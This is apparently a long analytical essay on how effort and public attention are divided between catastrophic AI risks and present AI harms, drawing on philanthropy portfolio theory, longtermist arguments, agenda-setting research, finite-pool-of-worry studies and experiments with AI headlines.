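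Spreading effort between two equally promising projects makes the result more predictable without raising the average. It is debatable whether people who want to do good should value that predictability. Karnofsky argues that philanthropists lack the investor's reason for caution, because a grant that achieves nothing has no consequence comparable to bankruptcy. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* observes that most people find it permissible to prefer a guaranteed 30 units of something good to a 50% chance of 100, and some decision theories allow that preference. If the units are lives, though, the cautious choice saves 20 fewer people on average, so someone who maximises expected good will take the gamble.

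It also matters whose risk a donor wants to reduce. A grant to prevent an AI catastrophe looks risky for the donor, because it will very probably make no difference. For the world it is closer to insurance, because it prevents the worst outcome if it works. Donors who care most about avoiding disaster may therefore have good reason to fund such a grant, though those more worried about wasting money may avoid it.

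### One organisation or the whole field

A field can be well diversified even if every organisation does only one thing. The careers charity 80,000 Hours warns against "single-player" thinking, in which people look for the best option while treating everyone else's choices as fixed. Its *Doing good together* recommends instead that members of a community list all the opportunities worth taking, work out the best allocation of people among them, and ask how they can move the community towards it.

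80,000 Hours suggests how the effective altruism community should divide its effort even if everyone agrees on the priorities. About 40% would go to the most effective area and 23% to the next one or two. The rest would go to research on priorities (12%), neglected areas that might one day become the top priority (15%) and areas with a high probability of success (10%). These figures are guesses, and 80,000 Hours warns that each could easily change by ten percentage points or more. Under this allocation, a majority of people should work on something other than the top priority.

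Who should do what depends on comparative advantage, that is, on what each person gives up to do a task. Suppose a veteran group can produce six liability briefs or six model tests a month, and a new group can produce four briefs or one test. If each group divides its time equally, together they produce 5 briefs and 3.5 tests. The veterans are better at both tasks, but they give up a whole test for each brief they write, while the newcomers give up only a quarter of one. If the newcomers write only briefs, the veterans need to write just one more, and together they produce 5 briefs and 5 tests. Similarly, 80,000 Hours advises that a doctor who considers AI a greater danger than pandemics may still do best by working on pandemics, since the community needs people working on both and has few doctors.

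This reasoning assumes that others respond to a donor's choices. If they don't, the single-player method is roughly right, and a donor should fill whatever gap remains. If they do, everyone may hold back in the hope that someone else will pay, leaving charities to waste months on fundraising. In *Effective altruism and free riding*, one contributor proposes working out how the whole world should ideally divide its effort, taking everyone's values into account, and then filling the gaps that suit one's own strengths. This approach is attractive, but people who rank the goals differently will see different gaps.

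Correlation matters at this level too. *USD1 billion grant to GiveWell* cites a warning by the writer Jack Lewars that when one funder dominates a field, a single mistake in its method or philosophy can spread throughout the field. Even a hundred grantees are therefore less diversified than they look if they all depend on one foundation's judgement.

### Portfolios for AI

Published arguments for a portfolio approach to AI mostly cover one part of the field. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governance cannot rest on a single forecast of progress up to 2030. It recommends a mix of measures, including different controls for different levels of risk, several layers of defence and regular revision, but gives no rule for how much effort to put into each.

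The most exact treatment, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), models how one AI company divides its computing power among research on more capable models, safety research and paying customers. In the starting scenario, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and Gan assumes, rather than estimates, a 75% chance of losing control of AI during an 18-month surge in capability. Gan then examines whether more computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their service now. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety work more time but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computers that the research would eventually free.

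In Gan's model, computing power for safety work is taken from customers or from capability research, and both have diminishing returns. Research speed follows a square-root curve, so halving research's share of the computers still leaves about 71% of its speed. Customers miss each unit of computing power more as they have less left, so a regulator willing to impose larger sacrifices should take a larger share from research. With a sacrifice worth about two months of customer services, safety work that is concentrated early and takes computing power only from customers cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed research lowered that chance by less than one further percentage point. In the model, taking computers from research becomes the smaller sacrifice once research uses more than 64% of them. According to one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts,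 at least 73% of its compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers. Gan's model has no workers, courts or rival firms, so it can't be used to decide how to divide effort among the four policy goals.

Philanthropists already hold looser portfolios. Coefficient Giving divides its work on the worst risks from AI into visibility, safeguards and capacity, and assembles sets of grants for other donors. Humanity AI, a fund backed by ten foundations, leans towards present harms. Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $18 Million, One Open Call*, a post on a company blog, counts five of the fund's twelve grantees as working directly with affected communities, including DAIR, and three as working on policy, including the AI Now Institute. Each portfolio is varied, but mostly within either the worst risks or present harms. Nobody chose how the combined funding is divided between the two,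 so a donor who wants to know where the next dollar would do the most good has to look at both portfolios.

### If extinction outweighs everything else

The strongest objection to dividing effort is that the goals may differ enormously in value. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which allows for at least 10¹⁶ human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. No programme against algorithmic bias can match that, so it seems all the money should go to preventing catastrophe.

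Bostrom takes a slightly weaker position and recommends a principle called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Bostrom calls it a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind, and accepts that there are other moral ends. The rule is not a complete guide for legislators, because they have particular duties to their constituents. But many donors do act from impersonal concern, so they need a better answer.

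Diminishing returns are a weaker reason to divide effort than their defenders tend to assume. If goal A is 100 times as valuable as goal B, rather than twice as valuable, B should get only about one unit of effort in 10,000 under the square-root curves. Karnofsky's steeper curve raises this only to about one in 700, and Karnofsky concedes that a gap of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns. The argument succeeds only where useful work on preventing catastrophe runs out altogether, and even then a donor could save the money for later.

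A better reply appeals to tractability. However large the stakes, they count only in proportion to the difference the next unit of effort makes. This is why *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues separately that the future is vast and that people can predictably improve it. Nobody can tell whether a given grant lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 100 million or raises it by as much. Safety research can itself make models more capable, as Gan notes, and enormous stakes magnify the harm from a mistake as much as the benefit from a success.

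This rules out arguments that rest on tiny probabilities, but leaves a strong case for preventing catastrophe where people can plausibly make a larger difference. That case holds even if we ignore the distant future. If the risk is anywhere near Hubinger's estimate, lowering it by one percentage point would save an expected 80 million people alive today.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the estimate of the stakes. Harris's summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* describes the simplest model, in which every century has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Surviving this century secures its value and a chance at later ones, worth v/r in all. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by fr, so the benefit is fr × v/r, or fv. Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, and eliminating it is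 worth one century, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

If each century is better than the last by a fixed amount, the ceiling rises to v/r. An essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog puts this at five centuries' worth of value for a risk of 20% per century. That is still more than most social programmes could achieve, but reducing the risk by one trillionth is no longer worth more than lifting several people out of poverty.

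Thorstad's result depends on the danger continuing. If humanity faces a short period of high risk followed by a very long period of safety, and later centuries are much better, then reducing the risk is again astronomically valuable. Thorstad considers several arguments for this pattern, including the hope that humanity will grow wiser or settle other planets, and finds them unconvincing. People who expect a well-controlled AI to protect humanity from later threats will disagree, and the dispute cannot be settled using Thorstad's model.

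Moral uncertainty gives a donor less reason to divide effort than one might expect, at least if the donor multiplies each moral view's probability by what would be at stake if it were true. Karnofsky describes people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a 99% chance of being misguided, because so much would be at stake if they were right. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) identifies a problem with some ways of making such comparisons. If a view on which 1,000 times more is at stake outweighs ordinary views, a less likely view on which 100,000 times more is at stake may outweigh it in turn, and so on without limit. Giving each worldview a separate budget prevents the one with the highest stakes from determining all the spending, though a strict maximiser will call the budgets arbitrary.

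*Beyond Existential Risk* also argues that someone who cares only about the long term should not pursue survival alone. For example, a world government might reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make all future life 5% worse by entrenching authoritarian rule. If a good future is worth 1, the expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95, but maxipok would still favor the government. The paper therefore gives weight to institutions that could become permanent, such as those that decide who controls advanced AI. In the forum discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one reader replied that the rule may still be a useful heuristic even if its strong form is false.

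This last argument supports some present goals more than others. Competition policy affects how power is distributed when advanced AI arrives, so it could itself qualify as a long-term priority. Recovering stolen wages would need similarly lasting effects to qualify. Otherwise, the case for it has to rest on what additional effort can achieve there, or on a moral view that puts people who are badly off today ahead of larger numbers of people in the future.

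## How issues compete for a place on the public agenda

People cannot save attention for later, whereas a donor who finds no good project this year can keep the money until next year. In a 1971 essay that Jonaityte and Warglien quote in *Attention and Organizations*, the economist Herbert Simon wrote that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". Reading takes time, so each extra article or briefing leaves people with less attention for everything else.

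The public agenda is the set of issues that the media, the public and policymakers treat as important at a given time. If it had room for only a fixed amount of concern about AI, every story about extinction would displace one about present harms, and the distraction claim would follow almost automatically.

In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) explained that problems compete for a place in many arenas, including newspapers, courts and parliamentary committees. Each arena has a carrying capacity, the number of issues it can hold at once. According to Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, an American network newscast had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* had room for seven or eight. Cable television and later the web added far more space, but people had no more time in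 the day. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average was no more than four or five.

Hilgartner and Bosk also described what helps a problem get selected. Drama helps, but a campaign has to keep supplying it, and novelty helps because audiences tire of hearing the same claim in the same words. A problem must also fit the routines of the institution that might take it up. A court needs a victim and a defendant, so a wrongful arrest caused by face recognition suits it better than a small chance of human extinction, which gives it nobody to compensate. Extinction is dramatic, but people campaigning to prevent it can rarely point to a new event. Wage theft by scheduling software happens every week, but it is hard to dramatize because it is hard to film.

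People also attend first to problems that affect them directly. Hilgartner and Bosk called the concern left over for other problems "surplus compassion", and Zhu notes that it shrinks in a recession, when people worry less about other countries. A warehouse worker whose pay depends on an algorithm has a direct reason to care about it, while a reader who will never apply for asylum needs surplus compassion to care about biased asylum decisions.

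Public attention is divided very unequally among problems. According to a summary by Geels and Penna, quoted in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number survive because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay on the margins. Most AI problems probably compete to survive in the middle group, where having a few dedicated reporters and campaigners matters more than being the country's most talked-about danger.

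### The issue-attention cycle

Few issues keep the public's interest for long. In 1972 Anthony Downs, an economist, described an issue-attention cycle with five stages, which the policy scholar Matthew Cahn summarises:

1. Experts and advocates recognise a problem, but most people have not noticed it.
2. A crisis alarms the public, and people are enthusiastic about solving it.
3. People realise what a solution would cost, and support softens.
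4. Intense public interest declines.
5. The issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention", with occasional revivals.

Downs based the cycle on his impressions of the environmental movement. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looks for it in US government records. The paper counts 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 on which the federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorts them by policy area. Almost every area had a clear peak decade for these changes. The peaks came at different times in different areas, usually while public concern was highest or just afterwards.

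In defence, welfare, transport and two other areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, did not follow this pattern, and we cannot tell from a count of reorganisations whether the new agencies did any good. Still, Peters and Hogwood noticed what Downs had mostly overlooked, that an agency set up while the public is alarmed has staff, a budget and clients by the time the public loses interest. If advocates of one AI goal have already secured an institution, they therefore lose less than they may fear when the public moves on to another goal.

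AI loosely fits Downs's cycle. The alarm of spring 2023 looks like the second stage, but the call for a slowdown put the subject back in the news in September 2026. The last stage of the cycle allows for such revivals, which makes the model hard to refute.

### Zhu's model of competition

Downs's cycle describes one issue at a time, whereas Zhu wanted to measure how issues take attention from each other. Earlier researchers had usually compared coverage of a single issue with public concern about it. In a preliminary test, Zhu found that leaving out rival issues exaggerated the estimated effect of coverage by 30% to 78%.

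In Zhu's model, concern about an issue changes for two reasons. Its own coverage wins over people who were concerned about something else (recruitment), and coverage of rival issues draws away people who were concerned about it (defection). With one rival, the change in concern from one period to the next is

ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

P is the percentage of people who name the issue as the most important problem, and Q is the percentage who name the rival. M is the number of news stories about the issue, and N is the number about the rival. All four figures come from the previous period. The constants b and c measure how strongly each story affects people.

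Suppose 20% of people name issue A and 30% name issue B, and that A gets ten stories in a week and B gets five. Let b and c both be 0.005. Recruitment to A is 0.005 × 10 × 30 = 1.5 percentage points, and defection from A is 0.005 × 5 × 20 = 0.5 points. The share naming A therefore rises to 21%, and the share naming B falls to 29%. If the coverage stays the same, the shares keep changing until the two flows are equal, which happens when twice as many people name A as B, the same ratio as the stories.

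The multiplication captures two plausible effects. When most people already name an issue, few remain who could start naming it, and many could stop when the news turns elsewhere. But the model assumes that b and c are positive, so it cannot by itself prove that issues compete. That assumption has to be tested against data. A negative value would mean that coverage of one issue increases concern about the other.

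Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990 to April 1991. Zhu measured coverage using the front page of the *New York Times* and the evening news on three networks, and public concern using national polls that asked for the most important problem facing the country. With three issues, news about one could draw people away from another in six possible ways.

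Two of the six effects clearly fitted the prediction. News about the deficit drew in people who had been concerned about the war, mostly around the government shutdown of October 1990. War news drew people away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August and again as the allied forces built up. Another two effects, in which news about the recession drew people from the war and from the deficit, were in the predicted direction but not statistically significant. The last two were significant but opposite to the prediction, since news about the war and news about the deficit each raised concern about the recession. Zhu attributes this to reporters covering the war or the deficit, who often speculated about the damage to the economy.

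Zhu concludes that competition is the predominant pattern, since four of the six relationships fit it. A stricter count, limited to the significant results, gives two for competition and two against.

The data also have limits. Zhu found 16 polls and drew straight lines between them, so at least 32 of the 48 weekly figures for public opinion are estimates. The three issues accounted for only about 40% of the answers, and national totals cannot show which individuals changed their minds. More basically, asking about the *most* important problem makes people choose. Someone who starts to worry about a war may change their answer without worrying any less about the deficit. Such polls are good at showing which problem people put first, but they are a poor measure of how much people worry altogether, which experiments on individuals can measure better.

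Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, studied the same question using Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. They found that the American public's agenda is essentially competitive, and that the balance between competition and cooperation did not change over that period. Television news, cable and social media all spread during those years, so the limit probably lies in the audience rather than the number of channels. But their measure has the same weakness as Zhu's, because it makes issues compete for first place.

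They also found that issues involving material values, such as economic and physical security, were more likely to compete, while postmaterial issues, which concern things like rights and the quality of life, were more likely to rise together. This only partly supports the hope that AI issues will help each other. Discrimination and privacy may be postmaterial concerns, but lost jobs, fraud and mass death are threats to security.

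### Related issues and rival ones

News about the war drew attention to the recession because reporters connected the two. If that is typical, related issues should draw attention to each other, while unrelated ones compete for it.

The best evidence that related issues can gain attention together comes from Sweden. The environment became an established news subject there by the early 1970s, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Spirals of Attention. Environmental Journalism in the Swedish News Media*. Monika Djerf-Pierre, a journalism researcher at the university, examined every environmental story on the country's main public television news programme from 1961 to 2010. When one type of environmental problem got more coverage, the others tended to get more too, rather than being crowded out.

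Her companion study, however, found that in times of crisis, news about the economy and wars crowded out the environment as a whole. Environmental problems thus gained attention together and also lost it together to unrelated news. A common cause, such as an election in which the environment was a theme, may explain some of this, and a single programme in one country is limited evidence. Few other studies could confirm the pattern because, as Lyytimäki (2015) points out in *Prospects for environmental communication*, researchers have usually studied one environmental issue at a time.

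The pandemic showed how severely an unrelated crisis can crowd out an issue. Rauchfleisch and colleagues (2021), in *How COVID-19 Displaced Climate Change*, used climate coverage in 34 Swiss news outlets up to January 2020 to project how much there would have been without the virus. Actual coverage over the following months was 46% below the projection, or about 60 fewer articles a day. Climate posts by Swiss Twitter users were 55% below projection. Campaigners tried to connect the two subjects, and 11% of climate posts mentioned the pandemic, but only 0.5% of pandemic posts mentioned the climate. Competition for attention was probably not the only cause of the decline, since the pandemic also pushed climate strikes online, and street protests had generated much of the earlier news.

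This asymmetry suggests that people working on a smaller issue gain little by declaring it linked to a larger one if those interested in the larger issue see no reason to mention the smaller. Reporters covering the Gulf War had a reason to mention the economy, because their audience wanted to know how the war would affect prices and jobs.

Attention to one issue can also fall as attention to a related issue rises. In April 2014 the South Korean ferry *Sewol* sank, killing more than 300 people, most of them schoolchildren. Many Koreans blamed the government for a botched rescue. Attention then turned to the ferry's owner, Byung-eun Yu, and critics suspected that the government was using him as a scapegoat. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang and Park (2017) counted references to Yu and the government over four months and found that when coverage of Yu rose, coverage of the government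 fell. The pattern held in both conservative and liberal media, and on blogs and Twitter, where space is not scarce.

The two subjects were very closely related, but they were rival answers to the question of who was to blame. A better hypothesis is therefore that two issues draw attention to each other when news about one gives people a reason to ask about the other, and compete when they are alternative answers to the same question. The same pair of issues can do both at different times. *Interplay between Public Attention and Public Emotion toward Multiple Social Issues* (Peng, Sun and Wu, 2017), a study of 265 million posts about five social issues, found both cooperation and competition, and found that the public's feelings about an issue affected which occurred.

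AI issues involve the same few companies, and often the same reporters and experts. A reader who learns how a language model works from a story about chatbots and fraud will find it easier to follow one about AI and biological weapons. Critics such as Lennard and Marcus also used the September 2026 warnings as an occasion to write about present harms. But a handful of opinion pieces is weak evidence that attention to one issue helps another, and they may have displaced more useful reporting.

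The *Sewol* pattern appears when someone asks which danger from AI matters most. A television producer who can book only one guest will choose either an expert on extinction or an expert on bias. The organiser of a summit with one theme, such as the one at Bletchley Park, faces a similar choice.

Some present harms may also be more closely related to issues outside AI than to other AI issues. Labour reporters would cover wage theft by software, and civil rights reporters would cover biased lending, even if nobody had ever mentioned superintelligence. A surge of interest in extinction risk should therefore have little effect on that coverage.

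A researcher could test this by counting stories about each kind of AI risk week by week and checking whether stories about fraud and bias increase or decrease after a burst of stories about catastrophe. The result would depend on whether the researcher used the number of stories about each risk or its percentage of coverage.

### Share and amount

Critics who say that catastrophe is taking over the debate are usually talking about the share of AI coverage that goes to present harms, which can fall even while the amount of that coverage rises. Suppose AI makes up 2% of all news, and three quarters of that is about present harms. If warnings of catastrophe then attract enough interest to raise AI to 5% of the news, and half of that is about present harms, coverage of present harms grows from 1.5% to 2.5% of all news.

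| | AI's share of all news | Present harms' share of AI news | Present harms' share of all news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2% | 75% | 1.5% |
| Afterwards, if AI news grows | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Afterwards, if AI news does not grow | 2% | 50% | 1% |

In the second row, present harms' share of AI coverage falls by a third, but the amount of coverage they get rises by two thirds. With AI at 5% of the news, they would get less coverage than at the start only if their share fell below 30%. In the third row, both their share and their coverage fall. For the media, the distraction claim therefore depends on whether warnings of catastrophe increase total AI coverage or only divide it differently. Growth in the total proves little if AI would have become bigger news anyway, because the coverage of present harms should be compared with what it would have been without the warnings.

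The extra 3% of the news must displace other coverage. That could be coverage of other serious problems, in which case a union might see more stories about AI at work and fewer about unsafe factories. But news organisations also print a great deal that isn't about social problems. *Situation or Social Problem*, a study of 475 newspaper articles on homelessness, found that the articles varied in how far they presented homelessness as a social problem. It concludes that one social problem does not necessarily gain attention at the expense of another. Similarly, much AI coverage concerns new products and share prices, and stories about AI's dangers can take space from those.

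The amount of coverage a problem gets is a better guide to whether people have a chance to learn about it than its share of all coverage. A reader who sees five articles about deepfake fraud instead of three is better informed, whatever else was in the paper. Share matters more when someone will take only one action. If a government intends to pass a single AI law this year, ministers will look at which AI problem ranks first, and a problem that has gained coverage but fallen to second place may get no law.

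### Time in a legislature

Public attention influences what politicians discuss, at least on some subjects. *Mutual Influences in Economic Agendas* (2024) found that between 1978 and 2018 the American media and public affected how prominent the economy was on the political agenda, but not the reverse. In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) found that the issues that worry the public closely matched the issues Congress discusses, but matched the laws it passes less closely.

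Jones and Baumgartner explain the difference by how organisations handle information. A person can think hard about only one thing at a time, which they, following Simon, call serial processing. An organisation can also work in parallel by giving each task to a different unit. The Postal Service delivers letters whatever the Energy Department is doing. Congress does the same with its committees, so a bill on liability for AI and a bill on AI at work can go to different committees and proceed at the same time. At that stage the bills hardly compete, except where they need the same members or expert staff.

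However, the whole chamber has to debate a controversial bill before it can become law, and the chamber debates only one bill at a time. Leaders must choose which bill comes next, and the more efficiently committees work, the more bills are waiting. Bills that didn't conflict in committee can then compete for the same week of debate. Sponsors can avoid this by combining them, but then opponents of either part have a reason to vote against the whole.

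Budgets, wars and appointments take most of a legislature's time, so an AI bill's main competitor is seldom another AI bill. Jones and Baumgartner describe a crowding effect in which a warning that would lead to action in a quiet period leads to none in a busy one. The capacity of Congress also rose and fell over the decades after the Second World War, partly because conservatives argued that government had grown too large and should take on less. Advocates of different AI goals therefore share an interest in persuading leaders to make time for AI at all.

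In *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress*, Lewallen (2024) compared disagreement over final decisions with disagreement in committee, which was measured by the separate "views" that members attach to committee reports. Issues that caused more conflict at the decision stage also caused more in committee. The relationship was short-lived and was clearest in three policy areas, including science and technology. A bitter floor fight over one AI bill might therefore make it harder for members to agree on others still in committee, but the two kinds of conflict rose at the same time, so it is hard to tell whether one caused the other.

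Sudden events can move an issue up the public agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three usually separate streams: problems people have noticed, solutions specialists have developed, and politics, which includes the public mood and changes of government. A law becomes possible when the three meet, which Kingdon called a policy window. A focusing event, such as a disaster or a scandal, can open a window by making a known problem hard to ignore. Scientists had warned about global warming for years before the heat and drought of 1988 made it a major public issue in the United States.

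The attention an event receives may bear little relation to the harm it does. Jones and Baumgartner note that more Americans died on the roads in the month after 11 September 2001 than died in the attacks, yet hardly anyone would have moved money from homeland security to traffic safety. Many disasters never hold national attention for long. The next opportunity to pass AI policy may therefore favour a goal that few advocates rank first. A fake video that ruins an election candidate would favour rules on deepfakes even if bias or biological weapons were doing more damage.

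Policy windows close quickly, so it helps to have a bill ready. Kingdon observed that many people in politics care more about getting their own solution adopted than about which problem it addresses, and an accident gives several such groups an opening at once. AI incidents prompted bills this way in 2026. If an AI system caused a fatal accident at a chemical plant, plaintiffs' lawyers could propose strict liability, unions could propose letting workers shut the system down, and safety researchers could propose tests before release. One law could include all three. But if the hearings turned into an argument over whether the developer, the employer or the regulator was to blame, the groups could compete for attention as the government and the ferry owner did in South Korea.

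## Whether alarm about one AI risk lowers concern about another

A committee investigating an accident may have time for only one witness, but a voter can be angry with the developer, the employer and the regulator at once. However, if people's concern is also limited, warnings about extinction could make them care less about biased software, even when newspapers and legislatures have room for both.

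According to the psychologist Elke Weber's "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources, so when they become more worried about one threat, they worry less about others. A weaker hypothesis is that people have a finite pool of attention, so those who attend more to one threat attend less to others but may stay just as worried about them. A mother whose child is in hospital may not think about her mortgage all week, but she will be no less worried about it when the bank rings. Losing people's attention is a smaller problem for campaigners than losing their concern, because people who are still concerned will respond when someone raises the subject again.

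Worry about one issue might also raise people's general level of worry. Ekinci and Van Lange contrast this idea, the affect-generalization hypothesis, with the finite pool of worry.

Several early studies supported the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so that more concern about one problem means less about another. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research in which Argentine farmers' concern about politics fell as their concern about the climate rose, and economic crisis seemed to reduce concern about the climate in Britain and the United States. But a recession also makes climate policy look expensive, and people may play down a problem they don't want to pay for, even if they could worry about both.

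### Worry about the climate during the pandemic

COVID-19 allowed a better test, because a frightening new threat arrived suddenly and for reasons that had nothing to do with the climate.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, studied the United States, Italy and China. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 spread, people paid less attention to climate change and terrorism, but they did not worry less about either. When a person's worry about the virus rose, their worry about climate change tended to rise too. Some people saw the two threats as similar, but this did not fully explain why the worries rose together.

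Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into lockdown. Ratings of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. In June 2020, 55% called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33% chose COVID-19. Meanwhile, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. Big climate protests and the Australian wildfires also took place between the surveys, and may have offset any drop in concern caused by the virus.

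A panel survey in Norway gives the idea of a finite pool of worry slightly more support. Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022), in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a ‘finite pool of worry’*, compared the answers of 7,998 people in January 2020 and January 2021 and found a small but significant fall in worry about the climate, mainly among those born before 1980. If fear of the virus had caused the fall, the people most afraid of infection should have lost the most climate worry, but Gregersen and colleagues found no such link among the 2,065 people who answered questions about both. Few Norwegians were very worried about catching the virus, though, so their pool of worry may never have been close to its limit.

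Twitter data, by contrast, suggest that alarm about one threat can lower concern about another. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, found that when COVID-19 cases and deaths rose, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets expressed less fear and anger. Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change* (2022) reports about 8 million climate tweets in 2019, 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025), which covers nearly 24 million posts from 2018 to 2022, also found less fear and anxiety in climate tweets during surges of the virus. The effect was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

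The smaller number of tweets is evidence about attention. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) provides similar evidence, finding that the sharing of climate content on Facebook fell by 80% in the United States in spring 2020. The calmer tone of the tweets suggests more strongly that worry fell, but the people who kept tweeting about the climate during a surge may have differed from those who stopped. If frightened amateurs stopped and professionals continued, the average tweet would become calmer even if no one worried less. Surveys that follow the same people avoid this problem, and they mostly found that worry stayed stable.

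Some survey evidence still supports the hypothesis. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* reports that people saw air pollution as less of a health risk in 2022 than in 2018–2019. However, the researchers surveyed different people each time and switched from face-to-face interviews to an online form.

People with one very large worry can still worry about other things. In autumn 2023, Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians, just over half of whom said the war had changed their lives completely. Almost half of the sample were rather or very worried about suffering extreme weather linked to climate change within three years. Without figures from before the invasion, we cannot tell whether that worry had fallen.

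Support for a policy may fall more easily than worry about the problem it addresses. Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite a survey experiment by Genschel and colleagues in which messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression produced less support for climate policy than messages about the climate alone. Gregersen and colleagues describe an American experiment in which people tended to favour policies against whichever threat they were focusing on. A voter could therefore stay worried about wage theft but give a law against it lower priority during a week of headlines about extinction.

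### Experiments with AI headlines

The COVID-19 studies are only a rough guide to AI, because the pandemic and climate change were separate problems, whereas warnings about extinction and about biased software concern the same technology. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the distraction claim directly in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance.

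One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They then asked for ratings of existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three scales:

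- Capability: how likely is AI to cause the outcome, or to be capable of causing it?
- Likelihood: how likely is the outcome within ten years?
- Impact: how significant would it be if it happened?

The first experiment used only the capability scale. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this scale might mix up likelihood and impact, so they measured the two separately in the second experiment and used all three scales in the third.

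The table gives the effects of the existential headlines. β is the estimated change in the average rating, in scale points. The P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so at the usual 5% threshold they could expect three or four false positives even if no headline affected anyone. The adjusted P value corrects for this.

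| Rating | Study | Scale | β | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
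| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

As intended, headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate risks are also positive. The only one that is statistically significant after the adjustment comes from the first experiment, where headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of immediate harm.

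The exception is the perceived impact of immediate risks, which fell by 0.42 points, just short of statistical significance. Such a fall would be psychologically plausible, because someone who has just read about the end of humanity may consider a biased hiring program as likely as before but less serious by comparison. That would be a real form of distraction. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, although that experiment was not an exact copy of the second. In the second, half the participants were British, and each person rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind. In the third, all the participants were American and rated every statement.

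The third experiment found no significant effect, but the true effect may not be zero. The unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large fall is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. To rule out a fall that matters, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, then recruit enough people to show that the true fall is smaller.

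In every group, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential catastrophe. They rated the impact of the two about equally, even though an existential catastrophe could end humanity. A ten-point scale cannot show that one outcome is a million times worse than another, so the impact ratings are a poor guide to how people would weigh the two risks in a real decision.

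Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than the public gets. In an article about warnings of an AI apocalypse, Fortune (2026) describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A single survey cannot detect a process that takes months. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) studied a longer exposure, a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, but its questions were about existential risk rather than present harms.

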